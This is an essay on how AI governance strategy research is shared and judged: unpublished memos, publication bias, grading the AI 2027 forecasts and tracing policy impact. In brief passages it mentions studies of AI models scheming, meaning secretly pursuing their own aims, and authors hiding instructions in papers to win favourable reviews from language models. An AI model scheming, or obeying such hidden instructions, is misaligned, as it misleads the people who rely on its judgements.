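The 12-page argument passes easily because nobody could do harm with it. The analyst worries about being wrong, and publication may embarrass the foundation, which has just paid for preparatory work on an agreement. But other funders are considering similar grants, so the foundation should publish the argument now as a working paper.

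The three pages on flaws are a data hazard, and rough numbers can help decide whether to publish them. Suppose publication would bring 2 units of benefit, because engineers elsewhere would suggest repairs, but there is a 5% chance that someone would use the flaws to defeat an agreement, causing 100 units of harm. The expected result is 2 − 5 = −3. Showing the pages to ten trusted engineers might bring 1.5 units of benefit and reduce the chance of misuse to 0.5%, so the expected result would be 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. The foundation should show the pages to those engineers now, and publish them once the designers have repaired the flaws. It should reconsider after six months even if the flaws remain, because secrecy will protect nobody if they have become widely known.

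Two other research groups already know about the flaws. If one of them wants to publish immediately, the foundation should explain its reasoning and propose that all three follow the majority. It should also listen to that group, which may know that an old textbook already describes the flaws.

The officials spoke in confidence, and with only two governments involved, even a summary might identify them. The analyst can summarize their worries in two sentences and ask each official to approve the wording. If one refuses, the public version should leave out that official's government. The pages about the applicant can stay private because few outsiders would benefit from them, but the applicant should hear the criticism and have a chance to answer.

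Before publishing, the foundation has to check that the public version isn't misleading on its own. Readers of the 12 pages alone might think the monitor is nearly ready, even though the analyst knows two ways to fool it. The working paper should therefore say that the current design has serious flaws, without describing them. A hardware security engineer with no stake in the project could read all 20 pages and add a signed note on whether the flaws undermine the argument.

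## What unpublished work does to the field

If the foundation keeps its 20-page chip-monitoring memo private, other people will plan their work without knowing it exists. Something similar seems to have happened by July 2021, when Muehlhauser published *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*. In the comments, he and a policy practitioner disagreed about whether anyone had been working on intermediate goals.

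### The exchange in 2021

Muehlhauser had warned in the post that it was very hard to work out which of these goals were worth pursuing. The practitioner, who had helped governments make long-term decisions, thought that almost nobody had tried and that the work looked fairly tractable. They gave three reasons:

- The published research included impressive forecasts but hardly any of the basic steps that planners take in other fields, such as listing plausible goals, comparing scenarios or running tabletop exercises.
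- They had asked people at several institutes, including GovAI and CSET, about gaps in research. The answer, time and again, was that nobody was doing policy research, or that it was a job for some other organisation.
- They had found it easy to identify good goals themselves. One was that the people with influence over AI should be well equipped to make decisions in a crisis. This led to policies such as clear lines of responsibility when armed forces buy AI.

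Muehlhauser agreed that little of this work was going on at any given time. But he said that people had done "a fair amount" of it privately over the years, and that it had usually failed to convince anyone who wasn't already sympathetic to its conclusions. Experts didn't agree even on goals like the practitioner's. Some who rejected such goals thought the goals would do little good, not that they would do harm.

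The practitioner's reading was good evidence that little had been published, but weak evidence that nobody had done the work, because any private work would have been missing from what the practitioner read. The conversations with institutes were better evidence, since their staff were more likely than most people to have heard of private work. But some staff may not have known about it or felt free to mention it, and others may have understood "policy research" more narrowly than the practitioner, who counted choosing the goals as part of it. The staff may also have been right about 2021, if the private work had come in bursts and most of it was over by then.

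Muehlhauser was well placed to know that private work existed, since he had tried to do this research himself and knew others who had. His reply is much weaker evidence that the work is hard. A memo can fail to persuade because the question is difficult, but also because the analysis is poor, the readers had already made up their minds, or only six people read it. Someone who could read the memos might be able to tell which explanation was right. The practitioner couldn't find out whether their authors had tried scenario planning or any of the other methods that seemed to be missing.

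The practitioner's third reason looks the weakest. It is fairly easy to think of a goal that sounds sensible, but much harder to show that it deserves money that could go elsewhere. The practitioner was probably right to suspect that the two of them meant different things by strategic clarity.

The practitioner was glad to hear about the private work, still surprised by the lack of progress, and keen to see more of the work in public. Some has appeared since. Rethink Priorities cited Muehlhauser's posts on strategic clarity as the reason for its 2022 survey, which began with the kind of list of goals the practitioner had looked for. CFG has also compared policy options across scenarios. The exchange is therefore a poor guide to how much public work exists in 2026, but it is still the clearest example of someone drawing conclusions from published work when much of the work was private.

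### Misjudged neglect and duplicated work

One effect of unpublished work, documented in the exchange, is that outsiders misjudge how neglected a question is. The practitioner read the literature and then asked the institutes, as a careful funder would, but still didn't learn about the earlier attempts.

Unpublished work can make a question look much more neglected than it is. Suppose organisations spend $10 million a year on a question, but outsiders can see only $3 million of it. A funder with an extra $1 million will think it is increasing the total by 33%, when the true figure is 10%, so it overestimates neglectedness by a factor of more than three. The hidden share in this example is 70%, as at CeSIA, but nobody knows the share for the field as a whole.

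Outsiders can also make the opposite mistake. A researcher who hears that people have "done a lot on this privately" may drop the topic, even if the private work consists of one abandoned draft. Muehlhauser's reply made this less likely by adding that little was going on at any given time. A rumour of private work can be worse than silence because it discourages people without giving them any useful information.

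Unpublished strategy research plausibly leads to duplication, but nobody has measured it. Two groups that write the same private memo usually won't find out. The nearest evidence comes from technical work. Transformer reports that researchers who study language processing complain about newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. They say the newcomers tend to "reinvent" existing methods because they don't engage with mainstream academic venues. But those methods were already published, so the example mostly shows that publishing prevents duplication only when people read the work.

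Some duplication is worthwhile. If two groups separately study whether chip controls would backfire and reach the same answer, their agreement is useful evidence. But if neither group knows about the other, the field funds both studies and nobody compares them.

An organisation could easily prevent much of this by publishing a list of the questions it has looked into, how long it spent on each, and whom to contact. The foundation could keep its analysis private and still disclose that it had spent six weeks studying whether to fund a chip-monitoring prototype. Occasionally a question would be too sensitive to list, but a few such lists would have given the practitioner in 2021 most of the information that Muehlhauser provided.

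### Assumptions that outsiders can't challenge

In an earlier online discussion, a researcher said they had heard about private discussions of AI strategy and later got access to some of the documents. The sample was small, though the researcher thought it was at least somewhat representative. All of the documents seemed to assume that a reasonable investment in safety would let developers build AI that was both safe and competitive, so the main problem was to stop them from underinvesting in safety during a race. Meanwhile, technical safety researchers were discussing the possibility that no feasible investment would be enough, in which case the world would at some point have to slow or stop AI development.

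The choice of assumption greatly affects priorities. If reasonable investment is enough, a law that makes every developer meet the same safety standard might solve most of the problem. If it isn't, that law could give people false confidence, and the foundation should care much more about an international agreement.

The evidence for the mismatch is one person's impression of a few documents. Another participant had the same impression of governance researchers who weren't closely involved in technical work, but other readers had no way to check. Someone suggested convincing technical researchers at the main organisations that safe, competitive AI was impossible, so that they would tell their governance colleagues. The first researcher doubted it would be that simple, partly because people didn't always voice their doubts in public. One acquaintance had left a safety organisation partly because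 they had concluded that the task, or at least the organisation's approach to it, was too difficult. Another had admitted privately that they had little idea how their research would eventually contribute to safe and competitive AI.

Another participant had a very different impression, but thought that they couldn't resolve the disagreement without talking about specific people, and set it aside. Readers had two incompatible accounts of what experts privately believed and no evidence for choosing between them.

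The discussion did make the disagreement more precise. One participant guessed that it depended on whether anyone could align the kinds of AI likely to appear in the next 25 years, how plausible extreme international cooperation was, and how much governance researchers needed to protect their credibility. This participant put the chance of extreme cooperation at about 5% and wanted more people to work on it, but was happy for a good share of governance researchers to continue with more modest measures. Those estimates are now several years old, but a newcomer can still dispute each of them, which nobody could do with the private documents.

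Private assumptions probably affect funding decisions too, though this is harder to document. Suppose a funder rejects the incident-reporting law because it believes, based on a private memo, that regulators ignore the reports they receive. The applicants may know of a regulator that acts on every report, but they won't know to mention it unless they know the funder's reason. Even if the memo is right, the next group of applicants will waste several weeks proposing the same law.

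A few people can also strongly influence priorities when the work is public. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and blamed the views of Anthropic's leadership and associated grantmakers. Whether or not he is right about the cause, the research was public, so he could read and criticise it, and students deciding what to work on could hear both sides.

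### Newcomers and strangers

People who want to see private work have to know somebody who has it. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently vetted applicants for a new team, told Transformer that it was much easier to deal with people he already knew than with "a random person from the internet". He was talking about hiring for technical research, but the same probably happens with strategy memos, since sharing a confidential memo takes at least as much trust as reading a job application. If so, the people who review private work will tend to be similar to those who wrote it and are likely to miss the same things.

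The best general argument for public discussion is that it reaches people the author doesn't know. *Why I Prefer Public Conversations* (Tomasik, 2012) lists this reason first. When a forum on utilitarian ethics asked its members how they had found it, more than half of those who answered said they had stumbled on it through Google. Only people who had found the forum were asked, so the answers don't show how many others would have joined if they had known about it, but a private document can't attract any readers through search.

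Tomasik also argued that strangers may give the most useful feedback, because an author is least likely to have met their ideas already. The practitioner in 2021, for example, knew how planners work in fields as distant as forestry, and found Muehlhauser's post because it was public. Public discussions are also easier to link to, search and preserve. An author can refer a colleague to an old argument without asking everyone who took part for permission.

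Tomasik's last reason, which he included mostly for fun, was that a future AI might read the whole internet to learn about ethics. It has held up better than he probably expected. People now ask language models to summarise what is known about a policy question, and a model trained on public text will leave out private work without indicating that any exists. Within seconds, its user can make the practitioner's mistake of treating the published work as all the work there is.

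### Errors that nobody corrects

The commenter who told Segerie that invisible work has no correction loop also publicly criticized his post, which led him to revise it. The post opened with a long list of important policy outcomes and then mentioned that CeSIA had taken part in some of them. The commenter doubted that CeSIA had caused the successes it seemed to be taking partial credit for. Segerie replied that he had already presented the question as open, but he accepted that the post's structure could flatter CeSIA. He edited it to say that CeSIA hadn't been in the vast majority of the rooms where these things were decided.

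Nobody outside can do the same for a memo that only one policymaker has read. The exchange doesn't document an error in any such memo, though uncorrected private errors are hard to document. The policymaker might also notice a mistake. An official embarrassed by repeating a false claim in a meeting will probably stop calling the person who supplied it. This check works for wrong dates and misquoted laws, but much less well for strategic advice, whose results may take ten years to appear and have many other causes.

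Private readers corrected some of Segerie's work too. A colleague pointed out that pressure from outsiders might have made the insiders' successes possible, and Segerie included the objection in the post. He also dropped a claim from an earlier draft that the general public has no power. The most important factor seems to be whether someone with different information reads the work and feels free to object. Publication makes that more likely, but a well-chosen private reader can sometimes be just as effective.

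### Five endorsements of one memo

When people can't read an argument, they have to rely on others who have read it. This is often sensible, but people can easily count the same evidence several times.

Suppose a funder thinks there is a 20% chance that strict chip controls would prevent a catastrophe. Five respected people then say they are convinced the controls would, all because of the same private memo. The memo has a likelihood ratio of 3, meaning a memo this convincing is three times as likely to exist if the claim is true as if it is false.

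The calculation is easiest in odds. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25.

- Counting the memo once: 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, and 0.75 ÷ 1.75 is about 43%.
- Counting five independent pieces of evidence: 0.25 × 3⁵ = 0.25 × 243 = 60.75, and 60.75 ÷ 61.75 is about 98%.

The right answer is 43%, so the funder should still think the claim is more likely false than true. A funder who doesn't know about the memo could easily arrive at 98%. If five more people read the memo and agree, the mistaken figure rises further, while the right answer stays at 43%.

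The 43% figure applies if the five people only pass on the argument they read. If each of them checked it carefully and would probably have noticed a serious flaw, their agreement is further evidence, and the probability lies between the two figures. But Muehlhauser said that private strategy work mostly persuaded people who were already sympathetic. If these five would have endorsed the controls whatever the memo said, their endorsements are almost no evidence for the funder, and the probability should stay near 20%.

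The funder can avoid most of the problem by asking each person what convinced them and whether they believed the claim beforehand. Two people with different reasons should count for more than five who read the same document. If the second person had relied on a separate, equally strong memo, the odds would be 0.25 × 9 = 2.25, a probability of about 69%. People can usually answer these questions without revealing anything confidential, though sometimes even the existence of a memo is secret.

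Double counting can happen with public work too, since the same blog post can convince five people. But a funder who can read the post can judge the argument directly, and has less need to count how many people agree with it.

### Results that stay in the drawer

Sometimes readers don't see even the conclusion of unpublished work, as they did with the memo in the example of the five endorsements. Suppose researchers finish ten studies of a policy, and five find that it would work while five find that it wouldn't. Their employers release 80% of the favourable studies and 20% of the unfavourable ones. Readers see four favourable studies and one unfavourable study, so the evidence appears to favour the policy four to one when it is evenly split.

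More research wouldn't correct the bias. If 1,000 studies were evenly split and employers released 80% of the favourable ones and 20% of the unfavourable ones, readers would see 400 favourable and 100 unfavourable studies and be even more confident in the wrong answer. If employers released 20% of both kinds, readers would have less to read but wouldn't be misled about the balance. A reader who knew the release rates could undo the bias by dividing each count by its rate (400 ÷ 0.8 = 500 and 100 ÷ 0.2 = 500), but hardly anyone outside the employers knows them.

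In *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (2014), Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits measured something close to this by following 221 experiments that an American programme ran for researchers between 2002 and 2012. Each experiment changed something in a survey, such as the wording of a question, and compared the answers. Experts had reviewed every proposal in advance, so the unpublished studies weren't simply the bad ones. The programme also kept a record of every experiment it ran, which is rare.

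| Result | Share of the 221 studies | Share of these that reached publication |
|---|---|---|
| Strong: most or all hypotheses supported | 41% | About 60% |
| Mixed | 37% | About 50% |
| Null: most or all hypotheses not supported | 22% | About 20% |

At these rates, if results were evenly split between strong and null, 75% of the published ones would be strong, which isn't far from the invented example. Most of the filtering happened before any journal was involved. The researchers never wrote up 65% of the null results, and among the studies they did write up, the strength of the result made no significant difference to whether a study was published.

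Franco and colleagues also looked at 26 emails from researchers who had abandoned null results. Fifteen thought the results had no chance of publication, even if they found them interesting, and nine had prioritized other projects. Two had gone on to publish papers that supported their original hypotheses, using smaller and less representative samples. Readers of those two papers would not have known about the earlier null results.

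*The file drawer problem in social science survey experiments* (Moniz, Druckman and Freese, 2025) studied later projects in the same programme and found that researchers still left null results unwritten, but substantially less often than in the previous decade. The improvement coincided with a movement for more open science, so norms may have helped, though the study can't show that they did.

The filter still looks very strong across political science. In *It must be very hard to publish null results*, Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026) used language models to classify about 100,000 articles published since 2010. Among the articles that relied on statistics, fewer than 2% of abstracts reported only null findings, while over 90% highlighted a significant one. They estimated that significant results were between ten and a hundred times as likely to be published as null results.

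That is far more than the threefold difference in the survey experiments, but the two figures measure different things. The larger one comes from a model and depends on assumptions about how often political scientists study real effects and how often their tests can detect them. It also includes authors who report a null result in the article but not in the abstract. The survey experiments had large samples, and researchers had worked hard to win the chance to run them, so they probably had more reason than most to publish whatever they found.

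A comparison from government is closer to policy work. DellaVigna and Linos, in *RCTs to scale* (2022), collected all 126 trials run by two large American "nudge units", which test small changes such as a clearer letter or a reminder. The average trial increased the share of people who did what the government wanted by 1.4 percentage points. In similar trials published in academic journals, the average increase was 8.7 points. Selective publication in the journals, made worse by small samples, explained about 70% of the difference, and differences between the nudges explained most of the rest.

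An official who had read only the journals would have expected effects about six times too large. As far as DellaVigna and Linos knew, only 16 of the 126 government trials had become academic papers at the time. In this case, the full set of trials gave a more accurate picture than the journals because it included the unpublished results.

### From experiments to strategy memos

None of these studies looked at AI strategy, and their numbers don't apply to it. Nobody has a complete list of strategy memos, so nobody can calculate what share is released. Most memos also don't test a hypothesis, so it isn't obvious what would count as a null result. The nearest equivalents are probably memos that conclude a popular goal isn't worth pursuing and memos that reach no conclusion.

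Even the direction of the bias is uncertain. Academics mostly shelve results that seem uninteresting, but strategists withhold work for several other reasons. An AI company might keep quiet about a finding that its products do harm. A safety organisation might withhold a frightening finding because it could help an attacker, or keep quiet about a weakness in an ally's campaign. The first two omissions make AI look safer than it is, while the third makes a policy look stronger than it is, so a reader can't correct for the bias by applying a standard discount.

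Strategy results probably go unpublished for the same reason that some survey experiments did. Nobody had to suppress those experiments, because researchers lost interest in projects that hadn't worked out. A strategist might do the same after spending three months on a question that turned out to have no clear answer. This fits fairly well with Muehlhauser's description of past attempts, most of which were private and persuaded few people. If people publish their successes and shelve their failures, the next person to try will underestimate how hard the question is, as the practitioner may have done.

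Inconclusive memos deserve particular attention. "We spent three months on this and couldn't tell whether it would help" is dull to read and embarrassing to write, but it can save another team three months, or at least help them avoid the same approach. Such memos also rarely contain anything dangerous.

Psychologists have tried a stronger remedy, the registered report, in which a journal reviews a study's design and, before anyone knows the result, commits to publishing the study. Briggs and colleagues cite an early comparison in which 96% of standard psychology articles had significant results, but only 44% of registered reports did. Some of the gap may reflect differences in what the researchers chose to test, but it is still striking. A funder could easily copy the idea. Before the foundation commissions its next study of chip controls, it could commit to publishing the main conclusion,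 whatever it is, except for details that would help someone do harm.

### What publishing wouldn't fix

Publication hasn't reliably led to agreement so far, which weakens the argument for openness. In 2021 Muehlhauser thought experts might agree even less than they had a few years earlier, perhaps because there were more of them and so more views. People have since published detailed arguments for a worldwide halt, for more advocacy and for many other priorities, and Coefficient Giving still wanted better strategic clarity when it last called for proposals. Readers can use published arguments to find the premise on which two people disagree, but they still have to work out who is right.

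Publishing work also isn't enough if everyone who reads it already shares its assumptions. A group of researchers quoted by Transformer compared studies of scheming, in which an AI model secretly pursues its own aims, with ape language research from 50 years ago. They warned that most of the papers came from a small, overlapping set of authors in a tight-knit community, who might be inclined to read too much into what the models did. Anyone could read those papers, but too few sceptics took them seriously enough to check them.

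Private discussion can be better informed than public discussion, because people mention facts and doubts that they would not publish. The mismatch between governance and technical researchers had stayed hidden partly because documents were private, and partly because technical researchers were reluctant to express their doubts publicly. The researcher who noticed the mismatch suggested, as a next step, a private forum where it was normal to discuss such concerns frankly. This would do little for outsiders, but if it brought the two groups together, it might correct the mistaken assumption sooner than carefully worded articles would.

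Readers of public work also see what authors want them to see. Segerie describes CeSIA's website as a showcase meant to maximise its credentials, and says it doesn't necessarily reflect what the staff do all day. Tomasik thought academia and industry both reward visible output. In his view, this tempts people to make disappointing results look better, or to push a plan through after others have found its flaws, because they don't want to waste months of work. A rule that everything must be public could strengthen this temptation. If the foundation had promised to publish every memo in full, the analyst who studied the chip monitor might have left out the two pages of doubts about the applicant's team, and the foundation would have known less when it decided whether to fund them.

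## Judging the quality and impact of strategy research

A year after paying for the chip-monitoring memo, the foundation's board will want to know whether it was worth the money. That could mean asking whether the analyst reasoned well, whether anyone used the memo, or whether using it made the world safer. The answers can easily differ, because ministers sometimes act on bad memos and ignore good ones, and a sound policy can fail for reasons nobody could have foreseen.

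In 2021 Muehlhauser wrote that it was very hard to do strategy research that is likely to be correct, convincing to others and thorough enough to guide action. This is partly because these demands conflict. An analyst who recommends only that regulators should hear about serious AI incidents is almost certainly right, but officials still won't know what to do. If the analyst recommends ten specific steps, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 60%. Caveats also make work less convincing. A legislator would rather hear that a law will work than that it has a 65% chance of working if the regulator hires engineers. And an analysis thorough enough to act on may run to 200 pages, which few of the people who need convincing will read.

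One compromise is to write both a full analysis and a two-page brief. Anyone judging the work should then look for the reasoning in the analysis and check that the brief keeps the caveats that could change a decision.

### Reasoning transparency and peer review

In 2017 Muehlhauser wrote a guide to what Open Philanthropy called reasoning transparency, which means making it easy for readers to work out how far an analysis should change their minds. He had three main recommendations:

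- Open with a summary that links to the details.
- Point out which considerations matter most to the conclusions.
- State how confident you are in each major claim, and what support you have for it.

He thought scientific papers often did badly at conveying how much confidence a claim deserved and what supported it, for example by citing a whole book for one claim without a page number. He listed 17 kinds of support, ranging from careful study of research the author is qualified to judge, to a source the author has forgotten. In one of his own reports, he estimated what some medical trials would cost, then told readers that the numbers came from vague memories of conversations and might be wrong by a factor of ten. He also wrote there that he was 70% confident of having missed fewer than five reviews of a certain kind, which a sceptical reader could test by searching for more.

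The chip memo could do the same in a few sentences, so that readers know which claim to challenge. It might give 80% confidence that engineers should build a monitor before diplomats draft an agreement, explain that this estimate rests mostly on talks with four engineers, and add that a government's offer to sign without inspections would change the conclusion.

This kind of openness exposes overconfidence and weak premises, and it can show that a conclusion came before the research. Muehlhauser told readers of his report on consciousness that he had held its four main assumptions before he began. But an author can be completely open and still wrong. Writing "80%" doesn't show that the author's 80% claims come true 80% of the time, and no author can list the considerations they never thought of. Muehlhauser recommends saying so when the reasoning relies on private conversations, which warns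 readers but doesn't give them anything to check.

Full transparency also takes a lot of work. A GiveWell review of one malaria charity had 125 endnotes, and Muehlhauser thought that most analysts shouldn't go that far. Open Philanthropy's *How We're Thinking about Openness and Information Sharing* argues that explaining nearly everything is right for GiveWell, which exists to make public recommendations, but was the wrong goal for Open Philanthropy. That seems reasonable for small grants, but less so for the judgements that determine how a funder spends hundreds of millions of dollars.

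Peer review brings in readers the author didn't choose. Good reviewers catch faulty methods, missing literature and conclusions that go beyond the evidence. They are less likely to catch an assumption their whole field shares, and they can rarely check what an official said in a private interview. They also usually judge whether a paper deserves publication, not whether a government should act on it.

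Peer review is often too slow, since a committee may vote before the reviews arrive. The reviews can also be poor. Transformer describes reviewing in computer science as compulsory, hard and unpaid, and reports that overworked academics increasingly leave it to ChatGPT. ICML, a major machine learning conference, has condemned the practice and banned authors from hiding instructions in their papers to get a favourable review from a language model. Law and public policy journals may provide better reviews, but they are unlikely to be faster. Online forums provide detailed comments within days, though mostly from people who share the author's outlook.

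The foundation could pay two reviewers to spend a week each on any memo that could affect a large grant. One should know the subject, and the other should doubt the conclusion. Publishing their comments with the memo would let readers see which objections the author answered.

### Grading AI 2027

Dated predictions give reviewers a public way to test strategy research whose arguments they might otherwise dispute for years. The best-known test in AI strategy concerns *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project assessed its own predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, which estimates that progress on quantitative measures was roughly 65% of the scenario's pace and finds most of the qualitative predictions on pace.

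For each quantitative prediction, the authors estimated a multiplier. A value of 1 means that reality kept pace with the scenario, and 0.5 means that it moved half as fast. The results varied a lot:

| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
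| Leading company worth $500 billion | By June 2025 | By October 2025 |
| Lead over the next US companies | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The headline figure depends on how the multipliers are combined. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which had mostly grown on schedule. Averaging by category gave 58–66%, while averaging all 15 predictions equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors preferred categories because they thought computing power was a weaker indicator of AI progress than the other measures. Their choice made the scenario look less accurate, which is somewhat reassuring about their motives. Still, a funder considering chip controls might care more about computing power and prefer a higher figure.

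Two other scores show how much judgement the grading required. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of coding task that models can complete 80% of the time. Progress on this measure was 1.04 times as fast as a central path in the authors' 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the path on their published graph, which contained an error. The authors reported both figures, and the 0.66 matters to a reader who had planned around the graph.

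The other score concerned uplift, or how much AI speeds up AI research. After publishing the scenario, its authors lowered their estimate of uplift in early 2025. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the scenario had uplift rising from 1.3 to 1.5 during the year, while the authors now think it rose from 1.1 to 1.3. The gain is 0.2 either way, but uplift has only reached the level at which the scenario started the year. AI Futures Project told a reader that the original estimate for early 2025 was too high because METR hadn't yet published a trial in which programmers took longer when they could use AI tools. A writer on the blog Second Thoughts misread the resulting score of 17% as meaning that uplift was 17% of the predicted level, and was told that the score measured the pace of progress.

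The authors graded their own work, and an outsider graded one prediction quite differently. *Checking in on AI-2027* calls the coding-test prediction "remarkably close" because Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 82% at the end of September 2025. It also gives Claude Opus 4.1 a score of 80% where the authors used 74.5%, perhaps because of different test conditions. The scenario started from 72%, so 74.5% is about a fifth of the predicted gain and 82% is about three quarters. The authors were stricter than the outsider here, so self-grading isn't always lenient, but the choice of score greatly affects the grade.

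Qualitative predictions leave even more room for interpretation. One reader asked how often companies would have to update their models for the scenario's "frequently" to be true. Another, commenting on the forum copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, objected that nobody can grade a claim that a model is aligned until something goes wrong. The authors also admitted that one prediction they counted as a success was already true when they published it.

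By the summer of 2026 they had raised their estimate to about 75%. Their August post, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), gives a range of 70–90%, depending on the measures and the method of averaging. Some of the increase may come from dropping the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which included the coding-test miss, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power. Leaving these out makes sense for estimating how fast AI is moving now, but it makes the new figure less useful as a record of the scenario's accuracy. Their biggest error was on a survey measure of how much the public thinks about AI, and they wondered whether they should have picked a better measure. Perhaps they should have, but forecasters who reconsider only the measures they got wrong will tend to look more accurate than they are.

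They also acknowledged other misses. In the scenario, China's government consolidates the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but as far as they knew, this hadn't happened.

Forecasters can limit their own discretion by setting rules in advance. State of AI Report's *Predictions* (2026), part of an investor-run annual report, promises never to edit a prediction after publication and gives a reason for each verdict. Its latest grading had two hits, five partial hits and three misses, so its success rate is between 20% and 70%, depending on how a reader counts the partial hits. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard*, an outsider's assessment of a different forecast, states what evidence would change its verdicts. The foundation could ask its grantees to leave published predictions unedited, explain each verdict and state what evidence would change it.

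### Why good forecasts don't validate advice

Even if *AI 2027* had been right about everything, that wouldn't show that the policy recommendations of its publisher, the AI Futures Project, were good. Judging advice requires comparing what would happen under different choices, and we only observe what follows from the choice that was made. Two advisers could predict the next three years of AI progress perfectly and still disagree about chip controls, because one thinks the controls would slow a rival and the other thinks they would wreck an agreement. The AI Futures Project publishes much of its policy advice separately, in posts such as *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, so readers can accept its forecasts and reject its advice.

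Even accurate forecasts of benchmark scores may not settle when powerful AI will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* points out that people can expect the same progress on benchmarks but disagree about how much it means. It describes this as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, and the company Mechanize.

A forecast can also score well on average but get the most important prediction wrong. According to a retrospective quoted by a commenter on the grading post, Ajeya Cotra's earlier forecast of when transformative AI would arrive was close on how much companies would spend and how far the price of computing would fall. But it assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, when the figure was about 200%, and that error was enough to throw off the whole forecast. Anyone using a forecast to choose a policy should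 therefore grade the predictions that the policy depends on and give the others little weight.

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland explained that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that working through a specific possibility is valuable even if it is unlikely. This is a good defence of writing scenarios, but it also means that a policy designed for one detail of a scenario, such as the consolidation of Chinese AI projects, needs separate evidence for that detail.

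A successful warning can make a forecast untestable. The August forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. If the companies keep to their September agreement to pace frontier AI development, slow progress in 2027 won't count against those forecasts, and nobody will find out how fast AI would otherwise have developed.

A forecasting record is still useful when advice depends on facts the forecaster has been good at predicting. If someone has correctly predicted how quickly models would learn to hack, their view on how soon companies need better security deserves extra weight. The same record is no reason to give extra weight to their view on whether China would sign a treaty.

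### Tracing a contribution

To find out whether research changed a decision, an evaluator can use contribution tracing. This means setting out the claimed route from the research to the decision, and checking each step:

1. Name the decision and exactly what changed in it.
2. Set out how the research could have caused the change, with dates.
3. Look for evidence that would be surprising if the claim were false, such as an unusual phrase that appears first in the memo and later in the law.
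4. Look for other people or events that could explain the change.
5. Estimate how likely the change would have been without the research, which is called the counterfactual.

CeSIA's disputed claims in 2026 show how hard the last two steps can be. When the commenter doubted that CeSIA had caused the successes listed in his post, Segerie replied that the only outcomes he attributed to CeSIA specifically were ones that outsiders could check, or soon would be able to:

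| Claimed contribution | What outsiders could check | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework | Whether the final questions match CeSIA's proposals | Whether someone else would have added them |
| A section on AI behaviours in UNESCO's draft on red lines | Whether the text resembles CeSIA's | Whether the draft will affect any government |
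| A video by the French news creator Hugo Décrypte | What the video covers | Whether it changed anyone's mind |
| A poll showing nine-to-one support in France for AI red lines | The questions and results | Whether an official acted on them |

These checks can show that CeSIA did some work, and perhaps that officials adopted its wording, but not what would have happened without CeSIA. For instance, CeSIA says it made sure the Hiroshima framework included a question for companies about whistleblower protection, but this idea was already popular among experts. Suppose the question had a 60% chance of being included without CeSIA. Then even if dated emails proved that CeSIA wrote every word of it, its work would have raised that chance by only 40 percentage points.

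Crediting several groups for one result is harder still. If a law needed both outside pressure and inside drafting to pass, the groups that supplied them can each truthfully claim that it wouldn't exist without them. If either group's work would have been enough on its own, neither can claim this. A funder who adds up grantees' separate claims will therefore count the law twice in the first case and miss it in the second. It would be better to ask what the grants changed together.

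Segerie also tracks how often official documents cite CeSIA's recommendations. Citations are easy to verify, but Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI argues that officials cite language they were already prepared to accept. A high count could mean that CeSIA has learned what officials want to hear. An evaluator could partly address this objection by giving more credit for recommendations that officials had previously opposed, or at least left out of an earlier draft.

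Funders have the same difficulty with their grantees' reports. European AI & Society Fund (2023) summarised what grantees had told the Fund that April, shortly before the European Parliament voted on the AI Act, but the Fund wrote the summary after it knew the result. It found that all of the grantees had significantly increased their capacity thanks to its money. That may be true, but grantees have an obvious reason to tell a funder so. The Fund's later article, *How ready are social and tech justice organisations*, credits public interest advocates, including its grantees, with victories such as the Act's bans on the most harmful uses of AI. Sharing the credit is fair, but a donor can't tell from it what any one grant achieved. The Fund also acknowledges that the Act lets companies decide for themselves how risky their products are.

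Even clear proof that research shaped a rule would not show that the rule works. According to Think Digital Partners' *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance* (2026), the institute found that harm to society is difficult to measure and that there is limited evidence that current ways of checking AI systems are effective. A strategist who helped make such checks compulsory may therefore have changed policy without making anyone safer.

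### External evaluations

Published external evaluations of AI governance think tanks seem to be rare. One of the closest examples is a review of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI and data science. UK Research and Innovation, the public research funder, assessed whether the institute met the expectations for a national centre. Digital Watch's *UK Research and Innovation review calls for reform* reports that the panel found excellent science, strong partnerships and valuable contributions to British research, but wasn't satisfied with the institute's value for money or its alignment with national priorities. The panel wanted a clearer strategic purpose and stronger delivery, and recommended better governance, clearer priorities and new outside scrutiny of the science.

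This review is a useful model because its verdict was split. A panel that looked only at the quality of the papers would probably have given the institute a good grade. The reviewers were independent of the institute, but the public body responsible for the review also funds it, so a funder who wants a completely detached opinion would need a different model.

An evaluation of the NHS AI Lab, a £170 million programme to bring AI into British health care, gives more detail about its method. Usher Institute's *Independent evaluation highlights impact and future potential of NHS AI Lab* says the team spent March to December 2024 reading documents, interviewing people, visiting sites and analysing impact. Health economists from an NHS support unit helped assess value for money. The evaluators reported significant progress and learning, which is a vaguer finding than the Turing panel's. Their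 site visits would also be hard to copy in strategy research, because it is harder to observe a memo influencing a minister than a hospital using new software.

Artificial Intelligence for Development (AI4D), an international grant programme, is closer to AI governance. Its current phase has a budget of £63.6 million, and FCDO, Britain's foreign ministry, lists responsible AI policies and regulations as one of its two intended outcomes. When the programme sought an outside evaluator in 2023, it asked that the evaluation include the views of civil society and others in the countries involved, as well as those of grant recipients, to keep any one group from having too much influence on the findings (CanadaBuys, 2023).

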